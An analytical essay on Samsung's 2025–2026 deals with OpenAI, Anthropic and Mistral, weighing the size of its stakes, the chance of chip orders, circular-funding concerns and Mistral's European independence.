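Samsung made agreements with three AI developers in less than a year. The first was a letter of intent with OpenAI in October 2025. According to Design & Reuse's *Samsung and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership* (2025), Samsung Electronics would supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The companies projected that OpenAI would need up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. DRAM is the working memory in computers, and HBM is made by stacking DRAM chips.

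Three other Samsung companies signed. Samsung SDS would help design and run data centres, and would sell OpenAI's services to Korean businesses. The group's construction and shipbuilding companies would work with OpenAI on floating data centres, which save land and are cheaper to cool but hard to build. The announcement did not include an investment in OpenAI.

In May 2026, Samsung and SK hynix bought shares in Anthropic in a round that valued the company at $965 billion (Moon, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix invest in Anthropic as AI chip demand surges*). *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to Invest Trillions of Won in Anthropic* (Financial News, 2026) put Samsung's investment at several trillion won, the largest by any of the three big memory makers.

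Moon wrote that the deal raised hopes of foundry orders, and there has been some progress since. In July, *美 매체 “앤트로픽, 삼성전자와 AI칩 생산 논의 중”* (강, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had begun early work on an AI chip and was talking to Samsung about making it. The chip would use Samsung's 2-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in the industry. By August, Anthropic had confirmed that it was developing a chip, but Samsung had not yet won the order (조, 2026, *앤스로픽도 AI칩 직접 만든다…삼성전자 2나노 수주 '촉각'*).

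| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Samsung's investment | None announced | Reportedly several trillion won | Undisclosed; up to about €1 billion (1.6 trillion won) under discussion in July |
| Chip business | Planned memory supply for Stargate | Reported talks about making a chip | Supply discussed in April, no contract announced |
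| Samsung's use of the developer's AI | ChatGPT and Codex for staff | Claude, including for chip design | Planned models on Samsung's own machines |

Samsung probably invested more in Anthropic than in Mistral, but it got a much smaller stake. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, even 10 trillion won would buy less than 1%. If Samsung wants influence over an AI developer, it gets far more for its money at Mistral. Anthropic looks like the better prospect for chip orders because it is developing a chip and is likely to need far more computing capacity than Mistral.

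### Is Samsung paying for its own sales?

Critics often object that in deals like these, suppliers are funding their own customers. A chipmaker buys shares in an AI developer, the developer spends the money on chips, and the chipmaker counts the sale as revenue. Demand then looks stronger than it would if the developer could spend only what its users paid. If users never pay enough, the chipmaker loses both the sales and the value of its shares. Telecoms equipment makers suffered similar losses in the early 2000s after lending customers money to buy their equipment.

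In this case, the money would return to Samsung indirectly. Samsung pays Mistral for new shares, and Mistral spends some of the money on data centres. It fills them with servers that contain NVIDIA's processors. NVIDIA buys HBM for those processors from Samsung and its competitors, and server makers buy ordinary memory from the same companies.

Little of Samsung's investment would return to it through memory sales, even on generous assumptions. Suppose Samsung invested €1 billion and Mistral spent all of it on data centres. Suppose servers made up 60% of that spending, memory made up a third of the price of each server, and Samsung supplied 38% of the memory, in line with its share of the DRAM market. Samsung would get back just under €80 million, or about 8 cents for each euro it invested, which is what its memory business takes in in a little over two hours.

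Even if Mistral spent the entire €3 billion on Samsung's memory, that would equal only 1.4% of the memory business's revenue from January to September. The objection applies more directly to NVIDIA, which also invested in the round and makes the processors Mistral buys.

The shortage is another reason to doubt that Samsung invested in Mistral to create demand for its memory chips. If Mistral didn't buy them, another customer would. For now, the investment can affect who gets Samsung's memory but can hardly increase how much Samsung sells.

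However, this kind of funding may be causing part of the shortage. AI developers account for much of the demand for memory, and some of their money comes from chipmakers, including Samsung. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the industry as a whole than to the Mistral deal.

If AI spending collapsed, Samsung would lose far more from lower memory prices than from its Mistral shares. According to 박's November report, the average price of Samsung's memory from January to September was about 3.7 times last year's average. At last year's prices, the same chips would have brought in about 91 trillion won instead of 336 trillion. The difference is more than 150 times the €1 billion that Samsung may have invested in Mistral.

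ASML, Microsoft and now Samsung are customers of Mistral as well as investors, so the fees they pay may count towards the $1 billion of recurring revenue. If they bought services only because they had invested, Mistral's business would look healthier than it was. There is no evidence that they did, but Bergqvist's figure does not separate shareholders' payments from other customers'.

### Do foreign shareholders weaken Mistral's independence?

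Mistral presents itself as a supplier that lets Europe avoid depending on American AI. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that it was important for Europe to have its own provider. Yet a Korean company led the latest round, and at least nine of the 23 named investors are American, including NVIDIA, BlackRock and the venture-capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. The Korean asset manager Hanwha had already invested alongside Samsung's venture arm in 2024.

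If foreign investors held enough votes, they could sell Mistral to an American company or move its research abroad. They could also press it to favor more profitable customers outside Europe.

TNW argued the opposite, that Mistral's ownership now fits its message. Manufacturers led its last two rounds, and a fund backed by the EU helped lead this one. TNW's view is too generous, because Samsung isn't European and American venture firms are still investing. But European shareholders do own a substantial share. ASML is probably still the largest outside shareholder, and Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance also own shares.

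Control depends on votes, which are not always proportional to shares. In June 2024, Mensch said that Mistral remained "fully under the founders' control", according to MergerLinks. Mistral has since sold shares in two much larger rounds, and reports on those rounds do not include the current division of votes. French law offers some further protection, because an investor from outside Europe generally needs the government's approval to acquire more than 25% of the votes in a French company that works on sensitive technology. Together, the investors in September's round bought only about 14% of the shares.

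The US government could issue the order that interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models in June because Anthropic is an American company, regardless of who owned its shares. It could not switch off Mistral's models by giving a similar order to an American venture firm with a minority stake in Mistral.

The US government has more power over Mistral through NVIDIA. The government already requires licences to export advanced processors to some countries. If it restricted sales to France, Mistral would struggle to expand its data centres and train competitive models, even if every shareholder were European. Such a step against an ally seems unlikely, but the June order also applied to users in allied countries.

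Microsoft could have more influence over Mistral as a customer than as a shareholder. If its commitment came to $2 billion over five years, for example, it would pay Mistral $400 million a year, a large sum for a company with $1 billion of annual recurring revenue. Mistral would have good reason to consider Microsoft's wishes when deciding what to build, even though Microsoft stayed out of the latest funding round.

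Samsung can accept most of these risks, because a model on Samsung's own machines would keep working if Mistral changed hands or lost access to new processors. But a European government that wants a lasting alternative to American AI needs Mistral to keep producing competitive new models, which for now requires American processors.
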